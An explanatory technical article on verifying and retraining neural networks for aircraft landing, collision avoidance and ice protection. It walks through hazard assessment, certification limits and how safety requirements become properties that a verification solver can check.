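# Verifying and retraining neural networks for aircraft landing, collision avoidance and ice protection

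## What the networks do in landing, collision avoidance and ice protection

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by running it on examples and adjusting those numbers until its outputs are close to the desired ones. Aircraft makers, avionics suppliers and research laboratories are developing networks to guide landings from camera images, advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft, and manage the equipment that keeps ice off the wings. A mistake in any of these jobs can endanger the aircraft, so a network's developers have to show that it is safe before it flies.

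That is harder for a neural network than for ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software to meet stated requirements, and an inspector can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. Nobody writes the numbers inside a network, and Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, points out in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that neither a network's layers nor its individual numbers represent design choices that can be traced to a particular requirement.

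### Landing

Airliners that land automatically today depend on either the radio beams of an instrument landing system or satellite navigation. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes vision-based landing as a backup, in which cameras could supply a position when those signals fail. Airbus demonstrated a "Vision Landing Application" in June 2026. According to SAE's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026), the company wants an additional, independent source of position that could also bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment.

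*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), an open collection of runway images from a group that includes Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describes three stages of processing. First, a network finds the runway in the image and draws a box around it. The second stage locates features of the runway, typically its four corners, in the image cropped to that box. The last stage can be ordinary geometry with no machine learning. It uses the runway's true dimensions to calculate the camera position and angle that would put the corners at those pixels.

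Estimating the aircraft's position is difficult because the runway looks small in the image. The *LARD 2.0* images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover a 60-degree field of view, so a runway 45 metres across spans about seven pixels from six kilometres away. If the software judged distance from that width alone, an error of one pixel could shift the estimated position by about a kilometre. Four corners carry more information than one width, but for errors above two pixels, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, still put the resulting position error at hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of flight. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) lists swapped corner labels, wrongly identified runway edges and misleading lighting effects as possible causes of a faulty position.

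A smaller network can help keep the aircraft's nose on the runway centreline after touchdown. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a hypothetical system of this kind. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed their own network. Each network turns an image into a sideways distance from the centreline and a heading angle. The flight management system combines the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The network's developers shrank each image to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels so that a verification tool could handle it.

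### Collision avoidance

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor is the ACAS X family of systems. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, issues vertical advisories, and ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, adds horizontal ones.

Both collision avoidance systems began as lookup tables, not neural networks. The designers divide all possible encounters into a grid of states, defined by factors such as the altitude difference, the climb rates and the time left before the aircraft meet. For every state and every possible advisory, they compute a score: the immediate reward for that advisory plus the slightly discounted expected score of the best choice one step later. The reward includes penalties for near collisions and needless alerts. The scores form an enormous table, and in flight the system looks up the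 current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

The table is too big for the aircraft's computer memory. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center put the raw output at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after thinning by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the scores. A network that stands in for a table or a slow physical simulation is called a surrogate.

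In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source imitations of the ACAS X designs, which much of the later research uses. Their vertical system, VerticalCAS, has 36.4 million states and nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". Replacing its table with nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, cut the storage from 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes, and the networks gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

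The 12,000-fold saving is not a like-for-like comparison. The networks leave out the other aircraft's climb rate because the safety analysis assumed an intruder in level flight, whereas 1.22 gigabytes is about what the full table needs with all 39 values of that rate. A like-for-like saving is closer to 300-fold, which is still large. The remaining 5.1% matters more. In some of those states the border between two advisories has probably shifted slightly and harmlessly, but an average cannot show which states those are.

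### Ice protection

Some clouds hold water droplets that stay liquid below freezing point but can freeze at once when they hit a wing. The ice can reach a critical thickness within minutes (Arizmendi, Bellosta and colleagues, 2021, *On Real-time Management of On-board Ice Protection Systems*). Anti-icing equipment, such as electric heaters or hot air from the engines, stops ice from forming. De-icing equipment, such as rubber boots that inflate along the wing's front edge, breaks ice off after it forms. Electric heating uses a lot of power. *Robust Optimization of a Thermal Anti-Ice Protection System in Uncertain Cloud Conditions* (Gallia, Arizmendi Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of roughly 10 kilowatts for a single-aisle airliner. Manufacturers heat generously as a precaution, because nobody on board knows exactly where ice will form and the physics programs that could predict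 it run too slowly to use in flight.

Researchers have tried learned models on several parts of this problem. Arizmendi and colleagues trained a range of models, including neural networks, on 1,000 simulated cases. The models use five numbers (speed, angle of attack, air density, temperature and droplet size) to predict whether there is ice at each point on a wing section. They can err by missing ice or by indicating that a clean wing needs heat.

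*Innovative AI-Enhanced Ice Detection System Using Graphene-Based Sensors for Enhanced Aviation Safety* (Farina, Machrafi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects new ice from the sudden rise in surface temperature when water freezes and gives off heat. Several models, including a small neural network, flag the rise, and a strip of graphene then heats up and melts the ice. The hardware was a laboratory panel 11 centimetres square with hobbyist computers attached.

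Other networks predict how ice grows. *Binary Icing Shapes Prediction via Principal Component Analysis and Deep Learning Method* (2026) describes a network that predicts the outline of the ice on a wing section from seven flight and cloud conditions. It also reviews an earlier network that ran 25,000 times faster than LEWICE, NASA's standard icing program, but quickly became less reliable outside the conditions in its training data.

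Choosing the heater power is the part of ice protection closest to control, and it has the least published work. Gallia and colleagues divided a fixed power budget among seven heaters, treating the cloud's water content and droplet size as unknown, as they are on an ordinary flight. They calculated the division on the ground, with an optimisation program and fast approximations of the physics, and did not use a network to set the heat in flight.

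### Inside a network, and why tests fall short

Most networks in these pages of research are feedforward networks: numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and leave at the other, with no loops. Each hidden layer, meaning each layer between input and output, does two things to the list of numbers it receives:

next layer = max(0, W × current layer + b)

Here W is a grid of weights and b is a list of offsets, both learned in training. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −3, inputs of 4 and 1 give 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, so the unit outputs 4. Inputs of 1 and 1 give −2, so it outputs 0. Each VerticalCAS network has three inputs, five hidden layers of 25 such units and nine outputs, one score per advisory, for a total of 2,934 weights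 and offsets. The output layer has no ReLU because scores can be negative.

Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Julian and Kochenderfer cared more about which advisory scored best than about the exact scores, so the loss for their vertical system penalizes scoring the best advisory too low at least 320 times as heavily as scoring it too high by the same amount. Because the loss is an average over examples, a network can have a very low loss and still give a terrible answer for some inputs.

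Testing finds some of those answers. The runway alignment network that Paul and colleagues selected had a test set of 26,396 images. If each of an image's 128 pixels could take only 256 shades, there would be about 10<sup>308</sup> possible inputs. Nearly all of them look nothing like a runway, but the ones that do still outnumber any test set. A collision avoidance network takes only a handful of input numbers, so a computer can check it at every point of the table. But a real encounter will usually fall between those points, where nobody has checked the network's answer. Testing alone cannot show the absence of errors, a point Valentin and colleagues cite from DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software.

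### Proof, counterexample and retraining

Formal verification means proving by computation that a property holds for every input in a stated region, including untested ones. Cofer describes its use on a collision-avoidance network built at Boeing. The network was expected to turn the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. The verification program Marabou analysed the network and found that it always does.

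A counterexample is a specific input for which the network violates the property. The same work found one in which an intruder was oncoming at the minimum distance and the network did not turn the aircraft away. A counterexample is more useful than a poor test score because an engineer can replay that exact encounter and work out what went wrong.

The obvious response to a failed check is retraining, which means changing the network's weights by further training. If a runway network trained on morning images fails at night, for example, engineers can add night images and train it again. Paul and colleagues report figures that suggest what to expect, although the figures come from separately trained networks rather than one network before and after retraining. The network trained only on morning images had an error score of 2.3 in the morning and 103.4 at night. A network trained on morning,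 afternoon, overcast and night images had a much lower error at night, 15.7, but a slightly higher one in the morning, 3.2. Any weight can affect any output, so a proof about the old network does not carry over to the retrained one.

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which the network is intended and permitted to work. The domain for *LARD 2.0* covers positions from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within 3 degrees to either side, on a descent path of 1.8 to 5.2 degrees, in good weather. The weather limit is partly for convenience, because some of the image sources cannot render night or bad weather. Good results within this domain therefore don't show how well a network would work in fog.

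The closed loop consists of the network and the aircraft or system it influences, whose response becomes the network's next input. In VerticalCAS, an advisory to climb changes the altitude difference, and the network receives the new difference one second later. An advisory that looks reasonable by itself may therefore lead, several steps later, to a position with no good advisory left. In ice protection, the heater changes the surface temperature that the detector measures.

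### How bad a failure would be

How much evidence a network needs depends on what happens when it fails. Paul and colleagues define a failure condition as one that affects the aircraft and its occupants and results at least partly from one or more failures. The FAA's system safety guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, uses five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. For small aircraft, the standards body ASTM defines a catastrophic condition as one that would kill several occupants, or kill or incapacitate a member of the flight crew, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Each class calls for a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorous development must be, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. Paul and colleagues class both lost and wrong steering after touchdown as catastrophic, so their alignment system is DAL A. An earlier example of theirs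 was DAL D because failure would have only minor consequences.

### Frozen networks and networks that keep learning

All of this assumes that the aircraft flies with the same network that the engineers checked, with its weights frozen before flight and any retraining done on the ground. Some flight-control research has instead let networks learn during flight. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) describes the largest such effort, which NASA and Boeing ran from 1999 to 2009 with a modified F-15B fighter. In its later phase, a network adjusted its weights in flight to compensate for damage and faults. It generally helped pitch control after simulated structural damage, but results with control-surface faults were mixed, and the aircraft tended to develop rolling oscillations that the pilot's corrections reinforced. The programme showed that complexity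 and unpredictable behaviour were serious concerns, especially for crewed aircraft. Farina and colleagues mention learning from in-flight data as a future step for ice detection. This would raise the same difficulty, because a proof about the network's original weights would not apply after they changed.

For a frozen network, the engineer first derives a safety requirement from the failure conditions and writes it as a property that a computer can check. The engineer then checks the network alone, which takes separate methods for camera images, before including the aircraft's motion. If a check finds a counterexample, the engineer retrains the network and repeats the checks. Another part of the system must contain any remaining errors before the engineer can present a case to the authority. To apply the method to another function, such as ice protection after collision avoidance, the engineer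 has to return to the failure conditions and find out which earlier results still apply.

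## Setting the safety requirement for each function

Engineers use a functional hazard assessment to identify a function's failure conditions. They list what the function does, then work out what would happen if it stopped or if it kept running with a wrong output that nobody noticed. They repeat this for each phase of flight, because a runway guidance failure that is harmless in cruise can wreck an aircraft just after touchdown. The severity class of each failure condition then determines its maximum allowed probability and the design assurance level.

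The FAA's system safety guidance gives approximate numbers for how rare each type of failure condition must be. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", about one in a billion per flight hour or less. A hazardous one must be "extremely remote", about one in ten million, and a major one "remote", about one in 100,000.

Those targets apply to aircraft systems, but a network only turns pixels or measurements into other numbers. Someone therefore has to work out which outputs would cause the failure and how wrong they would have to be.

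### A worked example: runway alignment

Paul and colleagues did part of this work for their hypothetical runway alignment system. They see a possible need for automatic landing when pilots are incapacitated, as on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. They assumed DAL A for the sake of the research, because their earlier DAL D example was too easy a test of their method.

The assessment has three levels. The top level covers two catastrophic failures, lost steering and incorrect steering. The second level covers the three camera-and-network units. It is also catastrophic if all three stop supplying corrections or if they together supply dangerously misleading ones.

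The network itself is at the bottom, with two example failures. In a robustness failure, the network returns a wrong correction because of a subtle distortion in the image, such as noise, tilt or stretching that the training images did not include. In the other failure, the input is unfamiliar, for instance after a camera is recalibrated or a processor replaced. A filter in front of the network rejects these images, so the network returns nothing.

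A robustness failure can therefore lead to incorrect steering, while unfamiliar input can lead to lost steering if the filter catches it. If the filter lets an unfamiliar image through, the network will still return a distance and an angle, which may be badly wrong. According to Paul and colleagues, how to define "unfamiliar" for complex inputs such as images is an open problem.

A network can also give a wrong output for an ordinary image it has not seen before. Paul and colleagues consider this normal behaviour for a network, but they still count it as a failure condition if it could cause a failure at a higher level of the system. A single unit cannot detect such an error because it has no other output to compare with its own, so they put three units in the design.

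### The network and its errors

The network has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 units, followed by two outputs. If the first layer just holds the 128 pixel values, the network has 2,290 weights and offsets, fewer than one VerticalCAS network. The images came from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, using a camera on the right wing of a virtual Cessna 208B as it moved along one runway at Grant County International Airport. To shrink each image, the developers cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divided the rest into 128 squares, and kept the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each square. They then shifted the brightness so that every image had the same average.

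They trained one network for each of four lighting conditions and a fifth on all 179,327 training images. Paul and colleagues report these error scores, where lower is better:

| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
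| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on all the images did better at night than the one trained only on night images, so the daytime images seem to have helped. It was still four to six times worse at night than in any daytime condition.

These scores are hard to relate to safety. They combine squared errors in sideways distance and in heading, which have different units. If the score is the sum of the two and the heading were always perfect, 15.7 would correspond to a typical sideways error of about four metres. That might be tolerable on a wide runway, but we can't tell from a typical error how large the worst one in a million would be. The images also show only one runway, from one wing, so the cameras on the nose and the other wing would need their own data.

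### The requirements

Paul and colleagues wrote four requirements, given here in slightly simplified form:

| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Each perception unit | Compute the angle between the aircraft's centreline and the runway's during approach and landing |
| The network | Compute that angle when it receives an image that has passed the filter |
| The training data | Include altered images covering all known, non-malicious variations that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions |
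| The flight management system | Announce that it cannot determine lateral position when all three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles |

The requirement on training data differs from the others because a network gets its behaviour from its training data, whereas programmers write ordinary software from detailed low-level requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore use this requirement to protect against robustness failures.

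As they stand, these requirements could not support a safety case. They give no accuracy figure, so a network that was off by 30 degrees would arguably still have "computed" the angle. The first two also omit sideways distance, although the network outputs it. Paul and colleagues describe the training data requirement as notional and leave its quality out of scope, which is fair for a study of how to structure a safety argument.

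The flight management system must trigger an alarm when all three inputs disagree, but this requirement doesn't cover errors that all three networks share. If darkness misled them in the same way, their answers would agree and there would be no alarm. Networks with similar training are likely to share weaknesses, and the night scores suggest that poor performance in darkness could be one of them.

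In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a hypothetical network that finds airport signs while an aircraft taxis. The system must recognise a sign less than 75 metres away. The network does not measure distance, so its matching requirement is to recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high. A limit of 500 milliseconds for the whole system becomes 100 milliseconds for the network.

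The numbers are arbitrary, as Dmitriev and colleagues say, but they illustrate how an error can arise when a system requirement is translated into a requirement for the network. A sign right beside the aircraft is less than 75 metres away, but it could be more than 30 pixels high. The network could then meet its own requirement and still miss a sign that the system has to recognise.

The same sign-reading network could also need very different amounts of evidence depending on how it is used. Dmitriev and colleagues assign it design assurance level D if it only reads signs aloud to a pilot, who can still see them. If it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign and the pilot can override it, the level is C. On a fully autonomous aircraft that steers by the signs, the level is B or A. A developer who finds a new use for an existing network therefore has to repeat the hazard assessment.

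### Automatic landing

The rules for automatic landing are the most quantitative of the three sets. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS AWO.A.ALS.101 Applicability* (2022) and the provisions that follow it set the general principle that an automatic landing must be at least as safe as a manual one. A manufacturer cannot argue that failures matter less because pilots will seldom use the system.

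EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) turns this into touchdown limits. In the "average" column below, wind, aircraft weight and the other variables all vary as they would in service. In the "limit" column, one variable stays at its worst value while the others vary.

| Event | Average | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
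| Touchdown more than 823 m past the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m past the threshold | not applicable | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outboard wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Landing load beyond the structural limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wingtip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

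The US counterpart is the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, an advisory circular with essentially the same average figures. It also covers the part of the landing that the alignment network would handle. From touchdown until the aircraft slows to a safe taxi speed, the outboard tyres may stray beyond 21.3 metres from the centreline in at most one in a million landings. On a standard runway, a tyre at that limit is 1.5 metres from the edge.

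A one-in-a-million probability is too low to demonstrate by landing an aircraft repeatedly, so EASA asks for a simulation that varies the wind, turbulence, weight, centre of gravity, flap settings and radio signal, plus enough real landings to show that the simulation is accurate. Manufacturers have typically flown about 100 of these landings. On their own, 100 successful landings would only rule out a failure rate above about 3%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the simulation.

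Both authorities wrote their criteria for radio and satellite guidance and included models of signal errors. Neither set of criteria has a model for the errors of a camera-based neural network, such as those it might make on a wet runway with the sun low. The touchdown limits would still make sense, but the applicant would have to build an error model for the network and persuade the authority to accept it.

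The FAA circular's treatment of satellite faults is a useful precedent. When applicants calculate the chance of a bad touchdown, they have to assume that a fault has happened, however rare it is. They can take credit only for the chance that monitoring equipment would detect it. They must then show that, for most of the touchdown limits, the aircraft would land outside the limit no more than once in 100,000 landings. An engineer could treat a network the same way, by assuming the largest error that the monitoring would fail to detect and checking whether the aircraft still lands safely.

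The calculation for the alignment network might go as follows, with invented figures. If the outboard wheels are 5 metres from the middle of the aircraft, the aircraft's centre can be about 16 metres off the centreline before the wheels reach the limit. If simulations show that wind and imperfect steering can account for 10 of those metres, the network's estimate of sideways distance can be wrong by at most 6 metres. The allowance for heading is tighter, because an aircraft moving at 60 metres per second and pointing one degree off course drifts sideways by about a metre every second. The tolerable heading error therefore depends on how long it lasts.

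### Lost output and wrong output

Paul and colleagues put lost steering and wrong steering in the same class. The landing rules often separate them based on whether the pilot knows about the failure.

Some automatic landing systems are "fail passive", which means that after a failure they disconnect and leave the aircraft steady so that the pilot can take over. Others are "fail operational" and can complete the landing after any single failure. Below 200 feet, the FAA wants the total loss of a fail-operational system to be extremely remote if the system warns the pilot. Without a warning, it must be extremely improbable, which is about a hundred times stricter.

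An airliner on a normal descent path takes roughly 16 seconds to descend the last 200 feet. A pilot who gets a warning can use that time to land by hand or climb away, and the applicant has to demonstrate that this works. Without a warning, the pilot may do nothing until the aircraft is visibly going to miss the runway.

A pilot has less room to recover after touchdown, but the FAA still distinguishes between losing a system with warning and a malfunction without it. The loss of a fail-passive rollout system must be "improbable", and the system must disconnect when it happens. A malfunction that prevents a safe rollout without warning must be "extremely improbable". An announced loss of the alignment system might well get a lower class than Paul and colleagues gave it if a pilot were ready to steer. Their equal ranking of the two failures is easier to defend for the version of their system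 with no human supervisor.

This affects how useful an input filter is. A filter turns some wrong outputs into missing ones, which helps a great deal if a pilot or a second system is ready to take over. If neither is, the missing output is also catastrophic.

### Collision avoidance

Collision avoidance is a last resort for when everything else has failed, according to the scope of the European ACAS Xu standard as listed by GlobalSpec. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and an uncrewed aircraft can also have a "remain well clear" function that prompts its remote pilot to keep a larger distance.

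Two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published the standard in December 2020. RTCA's version is DO-386, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), and EUROCAE's is ED-275, *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020). DO-386 is 1,935 pages long, and its second volume describes the algorithm's design. The landing rules, by contrast, set limits on the result and leave the method to the manufacturer.

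A network developer can therefore check the network against the lookup table. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the formal specification, so the network is correct wherever it gives the same advisory. They warn that a wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards the intruder. They also note that the full state spaces in the standards are up to 10,000 times larger than the open-source ones researchers use, so a network that matches the VerticalCAS table is still far from meeting the standard.

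Matching the table does not show how safe the table is. For that, analysts use the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it

A near mid-air collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Analysts draw many encounters from a statistical model of air traffic and simulate each one with and without the collision avoidance system. The risk ratio is the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters for versions 7.0 and 7.1 of TCAS II. When both aircraft followed their advisories, the risk ratio was 1.61% for version 7.0 and 1.59% for version 7.1. The laboratory also simulated other combinations of equipment and pilot response, because an advisory has no effect if the pilot ignores it.

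Regulators use simulations like these to make decisions. A later analysis by MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2022) supported the FAA's safety assessment and equipment standard for detect-and-avoid systems, the broader category of equipment that keeps uncrewed aircraft away from other traffic.

The risk ratio covers both the near collisions the system fails to prevent and those it causes. If a network stops giving advisories, the aircraft faces the same risk as it would without the system. A wrong advisory can be worse, because it can turn a safe pass into a collision. A wrong advisory from a table can do this too, but a network can introduce wrong advisories that the table never contained.

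Averaging over random encounters is a poor way to find rare failures. If a network gives dangerous advice in a situation that comes up once in a million encounters, a sample of 500,000 would more likely than not miss it, and the risk ratio would look fine. A low risk ratio is worth having, but a network also needs a requirement that covers every encounter in a stated region.

### Ice protection

The current US regulation, eCFR's *§ 25.1419 Ice protection*, requires an airliner certified for icing to be able to operate safely throughout the conditions in Appendix C, a set of limits on clouds of small supercooled droplets. The manufacturer must analyse the ice protection and then verify the analysis with flights in natural icing, where instruments measure the conditions. Tests in a laboratory or in artificial icing can supplement those flights but not replace them. The crew must also get a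 caution when the equipment is not working normally.

Some aircraft must also meet a rule for larger drops, the FAA's *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022). It applies to airliners with a maximum take-off weight under 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes), and to heavier ones if air pressure on the control surfaces feeds back to the pilot's controls. The conditions, in Appendix O, are freezing drizzle and freezing rain. The manufacturer must show that the aircraft can operate safely in all of these conditions, operate safely in a chosen part of them, or detect them and then safely leave all icing.

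Drop size matters because large drops can strike the wing behind the protected strip. The FAA's *Compliance of Transport Category Airplanes with Certification Requirements for Flight in Icing* (2014) defines drizzle drops as 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres across and raindrops as anything larger. Under the European guidance on Appendix C, which is in the same set of rules as EASA's *CS 25.1411 General* (2008), manufacturers should consider drops of only up to 0.05 millimetres when they work out where water will hit. The FAA also cites a 2009 review which found that technology at the time could not distinguish freezing drizzle from freezing rain in flight. That would make it hard to certify an aircraft for only one of them.

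#### Primary and advisory ice detectors

FAA (2009) introduced a rule on switching on ice protection in time, and manufacturers can meet it in three ways. They can install a primary ice detector, which either switches the protection on or alerts the crew to do so. They can combine an advisory detector with visual cues, such as ice on a windscreen wiper. Or they can do without a detector and have the crew switch the protection on whenever the air is cold enough and moisture is visible.

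The two types of detector could contain the same network, but crews depend on them differently. With a primary detector, the crew may have no other reason to suspect ice. The FAA therefore assumes that a failure without warning is catastrophic, unless the manufacturer shows that the aircraft can cope with unprotected flight in icing. With an advisory detector, the pilots remain responsible for watching for ice, but the FAA still treats such a failure as at least major by default because crews get used to relying on the detector. By default, a network would therefore need DAL A in a primary detector and at least DAL C in an advisory one.

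The required failure rates also depend on how common the weather is. For Appendix C, the FAA sets the probability of meeting icing at 1, so a primary detector gets no credit for clear skies. If its silent failure is catastrophic, the detector has to meet the whole one-in-a-billion target. For Appendix O, the applicant can assume a probability of one in 100 per flight hour. If a silent failure there is hazardous, with a target of one in ten million, the equipment that warns the crew can fail silently up to once in 100,000 hours:

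10<sup>−7</sup> ÷ 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−5</sup>

That is 10,000 times more lenient, although large drops are the more severe conditions. The hazardous classification is based on accident history. The FAA estimates that about one in 100 encounters with large drops beyond what an aircraft has been shown to handle would be catastrophic. It accepts this figure only for aircraft that resemble earlier designs, so a novel aircraft would need its own analysis.

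#### From icing rules to network requirements

A requirement for an ice detection network would have to set a time limit for detection. The FAA expects the manufacturer to demonstrate safe flight with whatever ice builds up before the protection takes effect. With invented numbers again, if the wing can tolerate 3 millimetres of ice, ice grows at 1 millimetre per minute and the heater needs 30 seconds to take effect, the network has two and a half minutes to detect the ice. The limit will be tightest in the part of the envelope where dangerous ice grows fastest.

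The network will also need to work at temperatures near freezing, when only some of the water that hits a surface freezes. The FAA warns that a detector may then miss ice forming elsewhere on the aircraft. This could be a particular problem for the graphene panel described earlier, because it relies on the heat that freezing water releases. The icing documents listed in the FAA's *Small Airplanes* guidance include AS5498, SAE's minimum performance standard for in-flight ice detectors.

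A network that controlled heater power would need a different requirement. The guidance in EASA's rules describes how ice that a heater melts but does not evaporate can flow back along the wing as water and freeze behind the heated area. A network that saved power by heating less could keep the front edge clean and still cause this "runback" ice, so its requirement would have to cover both the heaters and the surface behind them.

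### The three functions compared

| | Landing and rollout | Collision avoidance | Ice protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst failure | Wrong guidance near or on the runway, with no warning | An advisory that steers towards the other aircraft | Ice builds up while a primary detector indicates none |
| Time to recover | About 16 seconds from 200 feet; less after touchdown | Typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest | Minutes |
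| Who or what can take over | A pilot who receives a warning, or the rest of a fail-operational system | A pilot who sees the intruder, or the other aircraft's system; no further layer | Crew who notice the ice, switch on protection and leave the cloud |
| How manufacturers show compliance today | Simulation, backed by about 100 real landings | A standard that specifies the algorithm, and simulated encounters | Analysis, artificial icing tests and flights in natural icing |

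The extra time can make ice protection the easiest of the three functions only if the crew know that something is wrong. If a primary detector fails silently, all of that time can pass before they notice.

The numbers in the rules also measure different things. The touchdown limits are probabilities per landing, the risk ratio compares encounters with and without a system, and the icing targets are rates per flight hour. An engineer cannot apply a landing network's "one in a million" to an ice detector without working out how often the detector makes a decision.

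The functions also differ in how easily an engineer can determine the network's correct output. For collision avoidance, the table holds an advisory for every state in the grid. For landing, a simulator provides the virtual aircraft's exact position for each image, although a real camera may produce different images. For ice, the reference answer usually comes from a physics program that is itself an approximation, so the value of requiring a network to match it depends on how well the program has been checked. The FAA expects manufacturers to check such programs against data from icing tunnels, tanker aircraft that spray water, and flights in natural icing.

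## Writing the requirement as a property a solver can check

A requirement such as "keep the wheels within 21 metres of the centreline" is about wheels and a runway. A verification program, or solver, works only with a network's input and output numbers, so an engineer has to restate the requirement in terms of those numbers. Engineers call the restated version a property, and it nearly always has the same form:

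for every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in the permitted set Y

Here f is the network, and a counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y.

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked two Boeing networks with a solver that requires both sets to be linear, meaning that a finite list of linear inequalities can describe them. "The distance is at least 1,500 feet" is a linear inequality, and so is "the score for turning left is lower than the score for turning right". Nobody knows how to write "the image shows a runway" as linear inequalities, so camera networks need a workaround.

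### Collision avoidance: ruling out bad advice

The best-known properties of this kind come from *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver of the same name and tested it on 45 networks for ACAS Xu. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are five numbers: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the intruder's bearing (θ), its heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), and the two aircraft's speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak and strong turns to the left and right. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas VerticalCAS chooses the one with the highest.

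Three of the ten properties are:

| Property | Region X | Permitted set Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1: distant and much slower intruder | ρ at least 55,947.691 ft; own speed at least 1,145 ft/s; intruder's speed at most 60 ft/s | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |
| 3: intruder straight ahead and approaching | ρ from 1,500 to 1,800 ft; θ from −0.06 to 0.06 radians; ψ at least 3.10 radians; own speed at least 980 ft/s; intruder's speed at least 960 ft/s | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
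| 5: close intruder approaching from the left | ρ from 250 to 400 ft; θ from 0.2 to 0.4 radians; ψ from −3.141592 to −3.136592 radians; own speed 100 to 400 ft/s; intruder's speed up to 400 ft/s | "Strong right" has the lowest score |

Property 3 applies to 42 of the networks. The other three cover encounters where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another 60 seconds, so doing nothing may well be right.

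Property 3 rules out one advisory and allows any of the other four. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, argue that this is typical of networks that control vehicles, because engineers want to forbid unsafe actions without dictating the choice in every situation. Such a property is also simpler to check. An input violates Property 3 if it gives "clear of conflict" a score no higher than that of any other advisory, so the solver needs only one search. An input violates Property 5 if any of the four other advisories scores lower than "strong right", so the solver has four possibilities to rule out.

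The ten properties have become a standard test for solvers, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) used them for 186 checks.

A counterexample sometimes shows that the requirement was wrong. Property 2 covers the same distant intruder as Property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks it applied to. The *Reluplex* researchers later accepted this behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

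### Agreement with the source table

Treating the lookup table as the specification gives a more demanding property:

for every grid state s, the network's best advisory = the table's best advisory

X is now a finite list of points, and Christensen and colleagues call full agreement on them "strictly stronger" than an accuracy target. HorizontalCAS, which advises turns and is the open-source companion to VerticalCAS, has about 2.15 million grid states. A network with 99% accuracy could give the wrong advisory in about 21,500 of them.

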